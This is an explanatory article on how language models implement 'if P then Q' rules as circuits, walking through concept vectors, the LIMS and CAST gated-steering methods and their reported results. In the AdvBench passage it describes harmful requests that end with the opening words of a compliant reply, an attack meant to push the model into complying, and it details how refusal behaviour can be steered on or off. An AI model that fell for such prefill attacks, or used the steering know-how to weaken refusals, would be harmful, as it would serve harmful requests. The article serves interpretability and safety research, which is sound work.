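# Logical implication between learned concepts as circuits in language models

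## Concepts, circuits and what it means for one concept to imply another

In a language model, a logical implication between learned concepts is a link in the model's own computation that makes a behaviour Q follow when the model detects a concept P. A concept is a property of the input or output that the model represents internally. For example, P could be "this request is harmful" and Q could be a refusal. A model can represent P without producing Q. Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, points out that models can internally identify a hallucination (a claim with no basis in fact) and still frequently fail to reflect this in what they write. Researchers call the components that produce such a link, together with the connections between them, a circuit.

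The idea began with nerve cells. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once, and that any active inhibitory input stops it from firing. A neuron's firing then amounts to the proposition that its stimulus has occurred, and a net of neurons computes with such propositions. They drew small nets for "A or B", "A and B" and "A and not B", and showed how to build larger expressions from these. They warned that they did not consider the formal equivalence a factual explanation of how nerves work. The same caution applies to language models, whose units take graded values and whose concepts are seldom represented by a single unit.

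### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The model's activation at a given layer and position is the vector it computes there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

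Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, usually called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, which is how a word early in a prompt can affect what the model writes at the end. At each position, a head scores that position and the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream.

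The MLP works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give its standard form as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream. It is easier to follow one neuron at a time. A neuron multiplies the stream by its own list of weights, number by number, and sums the products (this is the dot product of two vectors). It adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Whatever remains scales a second fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the stream. So one neuron is already a small conditional: if the stream points far enough in one direction, push it in another. (Llama 3 and many other recent models use more elaborate MLPs.)

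Every component adds to the residual stream, so what a head contributes in layer 5 is still there in layer 30 unless something cancels it. Components can therefore affect each other across many layers. The model can be described as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, or smaller units, and the edges are the flow of information between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of this graph that is responsible for a given behaviour.

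### Concepts as directions

Concepts often can't be matched to single neurons, because many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing evident in common. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model may represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. It can do this if the concepts lie along directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

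The linear representation hypothesis is the related claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction moves the model's behaviour towards the concept. A single activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which a layer might score high on "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak".

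The best-known early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". This evidence was uneven. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false as it stands, since researchers have found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because any concept that turns out not to be a direction can be treated as an exception.

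How a concept is defined also affects whether it can be found in a model's activations. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers first used a linear classifier (a probe) to recover the colour of each piece from the activations, with 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probe instead classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model did represent the board, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour.

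A probe of this kind shows only that information is present. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a concept being linearly decodable from an activation and later computation using it to produce the output. This distinction matters a great deal for implications. To show that the model uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Two ways to get a concept vector

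The simplest method is a difference of means. Collect texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, record the model's activations on both, average each group, and subtract:

p = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

The assumption, which *SwordBench* (2026) states for image models, is that the concept's direction joins the centres of the two groups. The resulting concept vector, p, can be used for sensing, which means deciding from an activation whether the concept is present. A high dot product between the activation and p counts as a yes. The vector can also be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations to bring about a behaviour.

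A vector that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering a model towards it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both tasks on two small Gemma models, using 500 concepts and 144 training examples for each. At detection, difference of means averaged 0.942 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At steering, it averaged 0.239 out of 2, with a language model judging whether each response expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Prompting the model for the concept scored 0.894 on the same steering scale. A trained linear probe detected concepts about as well (0.940) but steered less than half as well (0.098). The absolute scores may not carry over to larger models, but the gap between the two tasks is reason enough to measure detection and steering separately.

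The second method needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. In its basic form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, it has two steps:

z = ReLU(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the activation, E and D are matrices, a and c are constant vectors, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z is a latent, and the corresponding column of D is its direction. Training penalises the squared error between h and ĥ and the total size of z, so that most latents are zero on any given input. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Training does not assign meanings to the latents, so a person or another language model interprets each one afterwards from the texts on which it is most active. One latent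 in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its value pushed the model's output towards the bridge.

Sparse autoencoders show the same gap between detecting a concept and steering with it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

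### Four things "P implies Q" can mean

The phrase covers at least four relations, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

**Material implication** is the "if … then" of propositional logic. It is false in one case only, when P is true and Q is false:

| P | Q | P → Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

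McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net without loops can compute a logical combination of its inputs only if that combination is false when all the inputs are false, because their neurons cannot fire without excitation. P → Q is true when P and Q are both false (the last row of the table), so no neuron in such a net can represent it. Modern units avoid this restriction by adding a constant. With true as 1 and false as 0, the sum 0.5 − P + Q is negative only when P is 1 and Q is 0, so a unit that fires when the sum is positive computes P → Q. Such a unit detects whether the implication holds but does not make Q true when P is true.

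**Inclusion** is the relation between concepts such as "dog" and "animal", where everything that falls under the first also falls under the second. Both are true of the same input, and neither has to cause anything. Inclusion has its own literature, partly because it causes problems for sparse autoencoders (the latent for the broader concept can fail to activate on some of its instances, a fault called feature absorption). Researchers have also tried to detect inclusion from the geometry of concept vectors. Lee and colleagues describe a finding that the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and a reply showing that the preprocessing involved can make random vectors nearly perpendicular too. The angle is therefore weak evidence for inclusion, and no evidence that detecting a mammal makes a model do anything.

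**Co-occurrence** means that P and Q tend to occur together. Researchers found in two models that linear relations between concepts tended to form for pairs that often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. If rude wording and harmful requests often coincide, a model's activations may show both at once, and a probe for one will partly track the other. Even so, removing the rudeness might not change the model's response to the harm.

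**A causal gate** is a component whose state determines whether, or how strongly, a later effect occurs. P opens the gate, and the open gate causes Q. We can test this by intervening, for example by replacing the activation that carries P with one from an input where P is absent. This method is called activation patching, and its results need careful interpretation when several conditions feed one gate. Unlike co-occurrence, the relation between P and Q has a direction. McCulloch and Pitts noticed that the present state of a net determines its next state but not its previous one, because an "or" can become true in more than one way. For the same reason, we can't tell from a refusal which gate, if any, produced it.

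The causal gate is the subject from here on.

### A gate in three dimensions

The basic form of a gate is

h′ = h + q·σ(p·h − b)

where h is the activation before the gate and h′ after it, p is the vector that senses P, b is a threshold, and q is the vector that steers towards Q. The function σ is a step: it is 1 when its input is above zero and 0 otherwise. Kalajdzievski inserts a circuit of this form into trained models by hand.

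Suppose a toy model's stream has three numbers, and its average activation is (4, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The harmful average scores 6.4 along p and the harmless average scores 1.4, and we set the threshold at b = 4. Let q = (0, 0, 3), and suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever the third number exceeds 3.

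Suppose a harmful request produces h = (3, 4, 1). Then p·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is above the threshold, so the step function gives 1 and the gate opens. This makes h′ = (3, 4, 1) + (0, 0, 3) = (3, 4, 4), and the model refuses.

A harmless request has h = (2, 1, 1). Then p·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the step function gives 0. This leaves h′ = (2, 1, 1), the same as h, and the model answers.

The inhibitory form turns this round. Q is the default, and detecting P switches it off:

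h′ = h + q·(1 − σ(p·h − b))

In an inhibitory gate with the same numbers, P is "the user has confirmed the order" and Q is asking for confirmation. With h = (2, 1, 1), P is absent, the stream becomes (2, 1, 4), and the model asks for confirmation. With h = (3, 4, 1), P is present, the stream doesn't change, and the model doesn't ask. This is McCulloch and Pitts's "A and not B" with A permanently on. They used inhibition to explain why a cold object touched only briefly can feel warm. In their net, a cold signal triggers the sensation of heat unless the signal continues, which blocks it. If the sensing part breaks and outputs nothing, an ordinary gate stops producing Q, while an inhibitory gate produces it for every input.

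### Three questions for every case

The rule holds exactly with the step function and numbers above, but only to a degree in a real model. Kalajdzievski claims only that his circuit "approximately obeys the logic". The toy gate can fail in three places, so there are three corresponding questions to ask about any circuit that is supposed to implement "if P then Q".

An oddly worded harmful request might give h = (2, 3, 1). This scores 3.6, just under the threshold, so the gate stays shut and P is not detected.

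*Does Q follow?* If q is shrunk to (0, 0, 1), the request (3, 4, 1) still opens the gate, but the third number only reaches 2, so there is no refusal. Sensing is perfect here, but steering is too weak, which is roughly the pattern in the *AxBench* scores.

A useful gate must leave the model's behaviour unchanged when P is absent. A chemistry teacher's harmless question might give h = (5, 2, 1), which scores 4.6 and opens the gate, a false activation. This is consistent with P → Q, which is true whenever P is false. Even a model that refuses every request satisfies "if the request is harmful, refuse", so the gate has to meet a stricter standard than the logical formula.

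## LIMS: a hand-built circuit for a single rule

The Logical Implication Steering Method (LIMS), which Kalajdzievski presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, puts the gate from the toy example into a real model. A person chooses a rule such as "if the passage doesn't contain the answer, say so", computes p, b and q from about a hundred examples, and adds the gate without changing the model's other weights. The experiments use Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Because the circuit is built by hand, researchers don't have to search for the components that implement the rule, and they can measure sensing and steering separately.

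### Building the gate from examples

The method starts with four sets of prompts. For the rule above, P contains questions whose passage lacks the answer, and not-P contains questions whose passage has it. Q contains prompts on which the model declines to answer, and not-Q contains prompts on which it answers anyway.

Kalajdzievski tried two ways to fill Q. The first was to run the unmodified model on P and keep the prompts on which it already behaved correctly. The second was to add an instruction to the prompt telling the model that the question was unanswerable. The first worked better, even though the unmodified model declined only 17 of the unanswerable training questions. The steering vector from those 17 could make the model decline every unanswerable training question, while the vector from the added instructions made it decline 14%.

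**The sensing vector.** Here h is the combined output of a layer's attention heads, before a matrix W converts it into the layer's contribution to the residual stream. Let m₁ be the average of h at the last token of the prompts in P, and m₀ the same average for not-P. The method takes the difference of means and then removes whatever part of it lies along m₀:

p = (m₁ − m₀) − proj(m₁ − m₀)

where proj gives the component of a vector along m₀. The result is at right angles to m₀, so the average not-P prompt scores exactly zero. Finally, p is divided by its length.

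In the toy model, the harmful average was (4, 5, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1, 1), with a difference of (3, 4, 0). The component of this difference along (1, 1, 1) is (2.33, 2.33, 2.33). Subtracting it leaves (0.67, 1.67, −2.33), which becomes (0.23, 0.57, −0.79) when scaled to length 1. The harmless average now scores 0 instead of 1.4, and the harmful average scores 2.9 instead of 6.4, so the projection also narrows the gap between them from 5 to 2.9. In a gate with a threshold, a higher b could have offset the 1.4, so a score of 0 matters more for the version of LIMS without a threshold, described below.

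The method chooses the threshold b from the scores of the training prompts in P, keeping the one that gives the highest F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of prompts opening the gate that belong to P) and recall (the fraction of prompts in P that open the gate).

The steering vector q is the average of Wh over the prompts in P on which the model does Q, minus the average over the prompts in P on which it doesn't. Both groups come from P, so the difference should mostly reflect the behaviour and not the condition. The method then multiplies q by a scale α. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model's text breaks down. Kalajdzievski searched between 0.2 and 10 for the value that most often produced Q on the training prompts in P. The search didn't take not-P prompts into account, so the method depends on the gate to keep q from affecting them.

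**Insertion.** W is the attention output matrix in block 17 of the model's 32, a middle layer that he picked without comparing it to others. (A later comparison of seven layers found that steering worked best there.) The layer's output changes from Wh to

Wh + αq·σ(p·h − b)

The gate operates at every token position, although p and q come from the last token only. Building it requires running the model on the examples, but not training it by gradient descent. On one task, memory use peaked at 18.9 GB, compared with 270.2 GB for the fine-tuning baseline.

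### The mergeable version

A standard transformer has no step function at this point, so LIMS needs a small change to the architecture. The mergeable version, m-LIMS, avoids this by leaving out the step and the threshold. With α absorbed into q, the output is

Wh + q(p·h) = Wh + (qpᵀ)h = (W + qpᵀ)h

Here qpᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is qᵢpⱼ. Multiplying it by h gives q scaled by the dot product p·h, which is what we wanted. Since qpᵀ has the same shape as W, the sum can replace W in the model's file.

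The circuit now changes the output whenever the score isn't exactly zero. A prompt that scores 0.1 gets a tenth of q, and a prompt with a negative score gets pushed away from Q. The projection gives the average not-P prompt a score of zero, but individual prompts fall on either side. m-LIMS works only if these small pushes have little effect on later layers.

In the toy model, the harmful request (3, 4, 1) scores 2.15 on the new p and the harmless request (2, 1, 1) scores 0.23. With q = (0, 0, 3), the third number rises to 7.45 for the harmful request and 1.68 for the harmless one. Refusal needs more than 3, so the model correctly refuses only the harmful request. But the chemistry teacher's question, (5, 2, 1), scores 1.47 and reaches 5.42, so the model wrongly refuses it. Shrinking q to (0, 0, 1.2) fixes this, because the teacher's question then reaches only 2.77 while the harmful request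 still reaches 3.58. Without a threshold, the size of q determines both how strongly the circuit steers and which prompts it affects. This makes α harder to set, and Kalajdzievski searched for it at intervals as small as 0.01 for m-LIMS, compared with 0.2 for LIMS.

### Four tasks with 100 examples each

He built a circuit for each of four tasks, using 50 examples of P and 50 of not-P.

- **HaluEval** tests whether a model can spot hallucinations. The prompt gives a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is hallucinated. P is a hallucinated answer, and Q is replying "yes".
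- **SQuAD 2** contains questions about short passages. The prompt tells the model to say that it doesn't have the information if the passage lacks the answer. P is a passage without the answer, and Q is declining. The test questions cover different topics from the training questions.
- **AdvBench** is a collection of harmful requests. Each prompt ends with the opening words of a compliant reply, an attack meant to make the model carry on complying. P is a harmful request, and Q is a refusal. The harmless requests have the same ending.
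- **GSM8K** consists of school maths problems. P is a maths question, and Q is chain-of-thought reasoning, which means working through the problem in steps before answering. The not-P prompts come from SQuAD 2.

On the first three tasks, he compared LIMS with 10-shot prompting, which includes ten solved examples in the prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a fine-tuning method that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO had 100 extra examples for choosing its settings, while LIMS had none.

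The overall accuracies, in per cent, give equal weight to P and not-P:

| | HaluEval | SQuAD 2 | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| LIMS | 83.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| m-LIMS | 84.7 | 79.9 | 94.8 |
| DPO | 98.9 | 61.9 | 99.8 |
| 10-shot prompting | 50.5 | unclear | 52.6 |

LIMS improved on the base model by between 18 and 30 percentage points. DPO did much better on HaluEval and AdvBench but learned almost nothing on SQuAD 2 from 100 examples. It needed 20,000 examples to reach 81.3% on SQuAD 2, about the same as LIMS with 500 (81.4%). This comparison is the paper's best evidence that a hand-built circuit can reduce the number of examples needed.

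The comparison with prompting is less convincing. For SQuAD 2, the main results list 78.6% for 10-shot prompting, but the breakdown by random seed lists 34.7%, 33.7% and 49.6%, so it isn't clear whether LIMS won by one point or by forty. On AdvBench, the ten solved examples left out the attack, but the data for LIMS included it, according to the sample prompts. When the solved examples also included the attack, prompting scored between 99.4% and 99.8%, better than either version of LIMS. Kalajdzievski excluded these scores on the grounds that such examples reveal the attack to the model. That concern is reasonable, but the circuit's vectors were computed from prompts containing the same attack. Of the three tasks, LIMS clearly beat prompting only on HaluEval.

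To check that the circuits did no harm elsewhere, he ran the modified models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades out of 10. The base model scored 7.30. The LIMS models for these three tasks scored between 7.30 and 7.33, and the m-LIMS models between 7.25 and 7.43. DPO lowered the score to 6.72 after training on HaluEval and 6.93 after AdvBench. The score was 7.33 after SQuAD 2, where DPO had hardly changed the model's behaviour. An average over general questions is a coarse check, because it would barely change if a gate wrongly opened for chemistry teachers.

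### Accuracy with and without the condition

The overall figures can hide a circuit that fails on half of its inputs. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of P prompts on which the model did Q, and the second is the percentage of not-P prompts on which it did not do Q. All the circuits and DPO models come from 100 examples. "Steering only" means adding q without a gate. A one-sided circuit implements "if P then Q", and a two-sided one adds a second rule, "if not P then not Q".

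| | HaluEval | SQuAD 2 | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.6 / 80.9 | 24.0 / 99.1 | 25.2 / 98.2 |
| Steering only | 99.3 / 2.6 | 92.8 / 40.2 | 80.0 / 45.2 |
| LIMS, one-sided | 78.0 / 79.6 | 75.5 / 83.6 | 73.6 / 96.4 |
| LIMS, two-sided | 68.9 / 97.0 | 89.8 / 32.8 | 73.6 / 99.3 |
| m-LIMS, one-sided | 93.3 / 30.0 | 76.7 / 83.0 | 96.4 / 93.2 |
| m-LIMS, two-sided | 82.2 / 87.1 | 0.0 / 98.6 | 89.3 / 92.7 |
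| DPO | 97.9 / 99.9 | 24.7 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.8 |

(In the paper's first version, the one-sided and two-sided LIMS figures for harmless AdvBench prompts are the other way round.)

The second row shows why the gate is needed. With q always on, the model labels 99.3% of the hallucinated answers as hallucinated, but also 97.4% of the correct ones. Adding the gate lowers the share of hallucinated answers it catches to 78.0% and raises accuracy on correct answers from 2.6% to 79.6%, close to the base model's 80.9%.

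One-sided m-LIMS is much less selective on HaluEval. It correctly labels 93.3% of the hallucinated answers, but it also labels 70% of the correct answers as hallucinated. This is probably because the search for α rewarded only performance on P, and m-LIMS has no closed gate to protect the other prompts.

On SQuAD 2, two-sided m-LIMS never declines an unanswerable question, whereas the base model declines 24.0% of them. Kalajdzievski thinks this is probably because a single α had to serve both rules, which left their strengths out of balance. With 500 examples, the same design declined 62.1% of the unanswerable questions. Two-sided LIMS instead declines too often, refusing 67.2% of the questions that the passage does answer. Adding the second rule made both versions considerably worse on SQuAD 2, although it ought to make the behaviour more exact.

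These failures don't appear in the overall results because, in five of the six cases, the reported figure is for whichever design did better on the test. For example, the LIMS figure for HaluEval is the average for the two-sided circuit, and the one for SQuAD 2 is the average for the one-sided circuit. Someone using LIMS on a new task would have to choose a design without seeing the test results.

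The paper's text says the base model refused 61.7% of harmful requests under attack, but the base model's row in the table shows that 61.7% is its overall accuracy. The model refused only 25.2% of those requests, so the attack was more effective than the text suggests.

The test for Q is fairly narrow. On AdvBench, a response counted as a refusal if one of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 400 characters. Kalajdzievski checked this measure by hand on the base model's responses and found no errors, but a steered model might behave differently, for example by apologising and then complying. The scores measure how often q produced the wording of a refusal, which is easier to produce than an actual refusal.

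### Switching on chain-of-thought reasoning

The maths rule is harder to implement with a steering vector, because Q is a way of writing that has to last for many sentences. It could work because earlier research had found that models often reason step by step without being told to, provided the answer starts with the right token. Kalajdzievski took q from the difference between maths prompts with and without the words "Let's first think step by step in our answer".

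The accuracies below are relative to the base model's accuracy with those words in the prompt, which counts as 100:

| | Relative accuracy | Tokens per answer, maths | Tokens per answer, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5 | 133.4 | 47.5 |
| LIMS | 72.2 | 150.4 | 47.8 |
| m-LIMS | 76.8 | 168.5 | 48.6 |
| Steering only | 72.2 | 254.9 | 100.3 |
| Base model with the added words | 100 | 197.7 | 82.5 |

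The gate works well here. LIMS lengthens the answers to maths questions and leaves the others almost unchanged in length, whereas the prompt and the ungated vector lengthen both. But the steering is weak. LIMS closed 38% of the gap between the base model's score of 55.5 and the prompt's 100, and m-LIMS closed 48% (calculated from the table). The paper describes LIMS as recovering most of the prompt's performance, but this is based on its total score of 72.2, not its improvement over the base model. Steering alone produced longer answers than the prompt did, but far fewer of them were correct, which suggests that q partly represents verbosity.

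The later paper *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a smaller intervention, changing one sparse-autoencoder latent at a time and only at the first step of generation. This fits the finding about the first token better than a gate at every position does.

### Predicting the circuit from its parts

Suppose the gate existed only at the last token of the prompt. For any prompt there would then be two possibilities. If the gate opens, the model behaves exactly like one that always has q added at that token. If it stays shut, the model behaves exactly like the base model. The two cases can't both occur, so their probabilities add up:

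Pr(Q) = Pr(sensed) × Pr(steering works, given sensed) + Pr(not sensed, and the base model does Q)

This is Proposition 3.3 in the paper, and the argument above is the whole proof. The proposition is an accounting identity, so it holds for any set of prompts and any p, q and b, including useless ones. It puts no lower limit on any of the terms, so it can't guarantee that Q follows from P. It also describes a simplified circuit, since the real gate operates at every token. It doesn't apply to m-LIMS, which has no open and shut states.

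The identity is still useful for finding out which part of a circuit is at fault, and we can test how well it describes the real one. The paper reports how often the gate detects P at the last token of the test prompts. For the other terms we need two assumptions: that the "steering only" row shows how often steering works on sensed prompts, and that the base model does Q equally often whether or not the gate opens. For HaluEval, the calculation is

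0.715 × 0.993 + 0.285 × 0.256 = 0.710 + 0.073 = 0.783

The same arithmetic for all three tasks gives these percentages on P for the one-sided circuits:

| | P sensed | Steering works | Base model does Q | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 71.5 | 99.3 | 25.6 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| SQuAD 2 | 70.6 | 92.8 | 24.0 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| AdvBench | 96.4 | 80.0 | 25.2 | 78.0 | 73.6 |

The predictions are within five points, and the middle columns show that the circuits fail for different reasons. On HaluEval and SQuAD 2, the gate misses more than a quarter of the cases, while steering seldom fails. On AdvBench, the gate catches nearly all cases, but steering fails on a fifth of the prompts. Results with more data support this explanation. With 500 examples, steering alone succeeded on 99.8% of the harmful AdvBench prompts, and the full circuit's success rate rose from 73.6% to 97.7%.

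The second assumption is wrong for SQuAD 2. In the circuit built from 500 examples, the gate missed 18.0% of the unanswerable questions. If the base model declined those questions as often as any others, the gate would miss a question that the model declines on 4.3% of the prompts. This happened on 0.3%. The base model also fails to decline almost all the questions that the gate misses, so it rarely makes up for the gate's misses.

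On not-P, the simplified circuit can be further from the real one. For SQuAD 2 with 100 examples, the gate wrongly opened at the last token on 10.5% of the answerable questions, and the base model wrongly declined 0.9%. Even if steering worked every time, the identity would give at most 11.4% wrong refusals, but the real circuit produced 16.4%. The extra refusals probably come from earlier tokens. At the second, third and fourth tokens from the end, the gate opened on at least 98% of the prompts, whether or not the passage contained the answer. With 500 examples, the gate's opening rate at the second-last token fell to 44% for answerable questions, and the identity was much closer, giving 15.9% wrong refusals against 17.0% measured.

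Kalajdzievski made a similar comparison, estimating the terms from the training examples. He reports a close match for the circuits built from 100 examples. For those built from 500, he notes that the false positive rate fell outside the 95% confidence interval and suggests interference from other tokens as a possible cause.

### What the gate may really be sensing

A high detection score shows that p separates the two sets of prompts, but the sets may differ in more ways than the intended one. Kalajdzievski found that answer length alone identifies hallucinations in HaluEval with 85% accuracy, while his gate scored 83.6%. Detection was best in the first layer, which is too early for the model to have compared the answer with the passage in any depth. These results don't prove that the gate in block 17 relies on length, but its score doesn't rule that out, so the rule might in practice be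 "if the answer is long, say yes". Testing the gate on hallucinated and correct answers of equal length would help settle the question.

The same doubt applies to AdvBench and GSM8K, since detection was already strong in the early layers for both. In GSM8K, the presence of numbers may be enough to identify a maths problem. The paper also tests transfer to GSM-Symbolic, which varies details in GSM8K problems, such as names and numbers. This can show whether a circuit depends on the particular problems it came from, but a gate that detects numbers would still pass because the new versions also contain numbers.

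SQuAD 2 gives the best evidence that LIMS can detect something like the intended concept, because its test topics don't occur in the training data and detection was poor in the early layers but improved markedly from the middle ones. However, the SQuAD 2 circuit is also among the least reliable at detecting its condition. It had the most false activations of any task, and its detection rate on P dropped from 88.0% on the training questions to 70.6% on the new topics.

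LIMS seems to have no published replication yet. The nearest evidence comes from *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), which tested a related gate that compares each token's activation with stored examples and steers only if they are similar enough. On a fallacy identification task, the gate opened on 98% of tokens, so it had almost no effect. It had separated its own reference texts well (0.88), but these were short conclusion sentences, and the activations from the task looked different. The LIMS experiments avoid this problem because their training and test prompts come from the same dataset and share a format. Users' prompts would vary much more, so a threshold fitted to 100 similar examples could easily be wrong for them.

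Kalajdzievski argues that the gate shouldn't open on other tasks because, in a space with so many dimensions, p should be nearly at right angles to unrelated activations. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that some overlap is unavoidable once a model has more concepts than dimensions, which limits this kind of argument. A small overlap doesn't affect LIMS if the score stays under the threshold, but in m-LIMS every overlap adds or subtracts a little of q. The MT-Bench scores suggest that this does little harm on ordinary questions, at least with one circuit in the model.

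## CAST and its successors: steering only when a condition is met

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds the same kind of gate to a model as LIMS does, but it checks the condition only once, on the user's prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (September 2024) designed it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* to make a model refuse some categories of request and answer the rest. Later methods kept the gate but changed how it detects its condition, how often it checks, and which parts of the activation the steering vector can change.

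### Building and running the gate

For each layer, CAST computes a condition vector c to detect the condition and a behaviour vector v to steer the model. For v, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals or compliant answers, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each opening. For c, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of harmful and harmless prompts.

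In both cases they subtracted the overall mean from the activations and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the examples varied most. If harmful and harmless prompts differ from each other more than prompts within each group do, this direction is close to the difference between the group means. If something else varies more, PCA can find that instead, because it doesn't use the labels.

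The gate is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·αv

where proj_c h is the component of the activation h along c, and sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. The function f is a step, as in the toy gate, with threshold θ. Working through the algebra, the similarity comes to |c·h| / (|c||h|). It depends on the angle between the activation and the line through c, and not on the activation's length. (In practice, the code also applies a tanh function to the projection.)

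In the toy model, with c = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the harmful request (3, 4, 1) scores 0.98 and the harmless one (2, 1, 1) scores 0.82. The oddly worded request (2, 3, 1), which the dot-product gate missed, scores 0.96. The chemistry teacher's question (5, 2, 1), for which that gate wrongly opened, scores 0.84. A threshold of 0.9 therefore classifies all four correctly, but one could just as easily invent prompts for which length matters and angle doesn't.

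CAST searches over layers, thresholds and directions of comparison (above or below the threshold) for the combination with the highest F1 on the training prompts. The search includes direction because at some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, CAST steers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

A model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, and CAST checks the condition during that pass. If the gate opens, CAST adds αv at the chosen layers (15 and 17 to 24 in Hermes 2 Pro) in every later pass, and so to every token of the answer. If the gate stays shut, the model writes the whole answer unmodified. The paper's main text also mentions conditions in generated text, but its appendix specifies that the check happens only on the first pass.

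### Refusals in seven models

The main experiment implements the rule "if the prompt is harmful, refuse". For training, another language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts based on Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harm. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Lee and colleagues then tested the gate on 450 Sorry-Bench prompts and 500 Alpaca prompts not used in training.

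Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The last column gives an estimate, explained after the table, of how often the gate opened.

| | Base model | Vector always on | CAST | Gate opens (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 | 83 / 2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 76 / 3 |
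| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 | 82 / 1 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 | 83 / 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 | 81 / 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 | – / 0 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 | 78 / 1 |

The gate removes nearly all the unwanted refusals. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

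The accounting identity from LIMS suits CAST better than LIMS itself, because a CAST gate has a single state for each prompt. Under the same two assumptions as before, the share of prompts that open the gate is

(CAST − base model) / (always on − base model)

For harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro, the estimate is (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3), or 81%. The gate seems to miss about a fifth of harmful prompts in six of the models, though the true figure is somewhat lower if the gate and the base model tend to miss the same ones. Danube also has a steering problem, since it refuses only 77.1% of harmful prompts even with the vector always on. The estimate fails for Qwen 32B, where CAST produced more refusals than constant steering. Either this is noise, or the vector sometimes prevents a refusal that the model would have made by itself.

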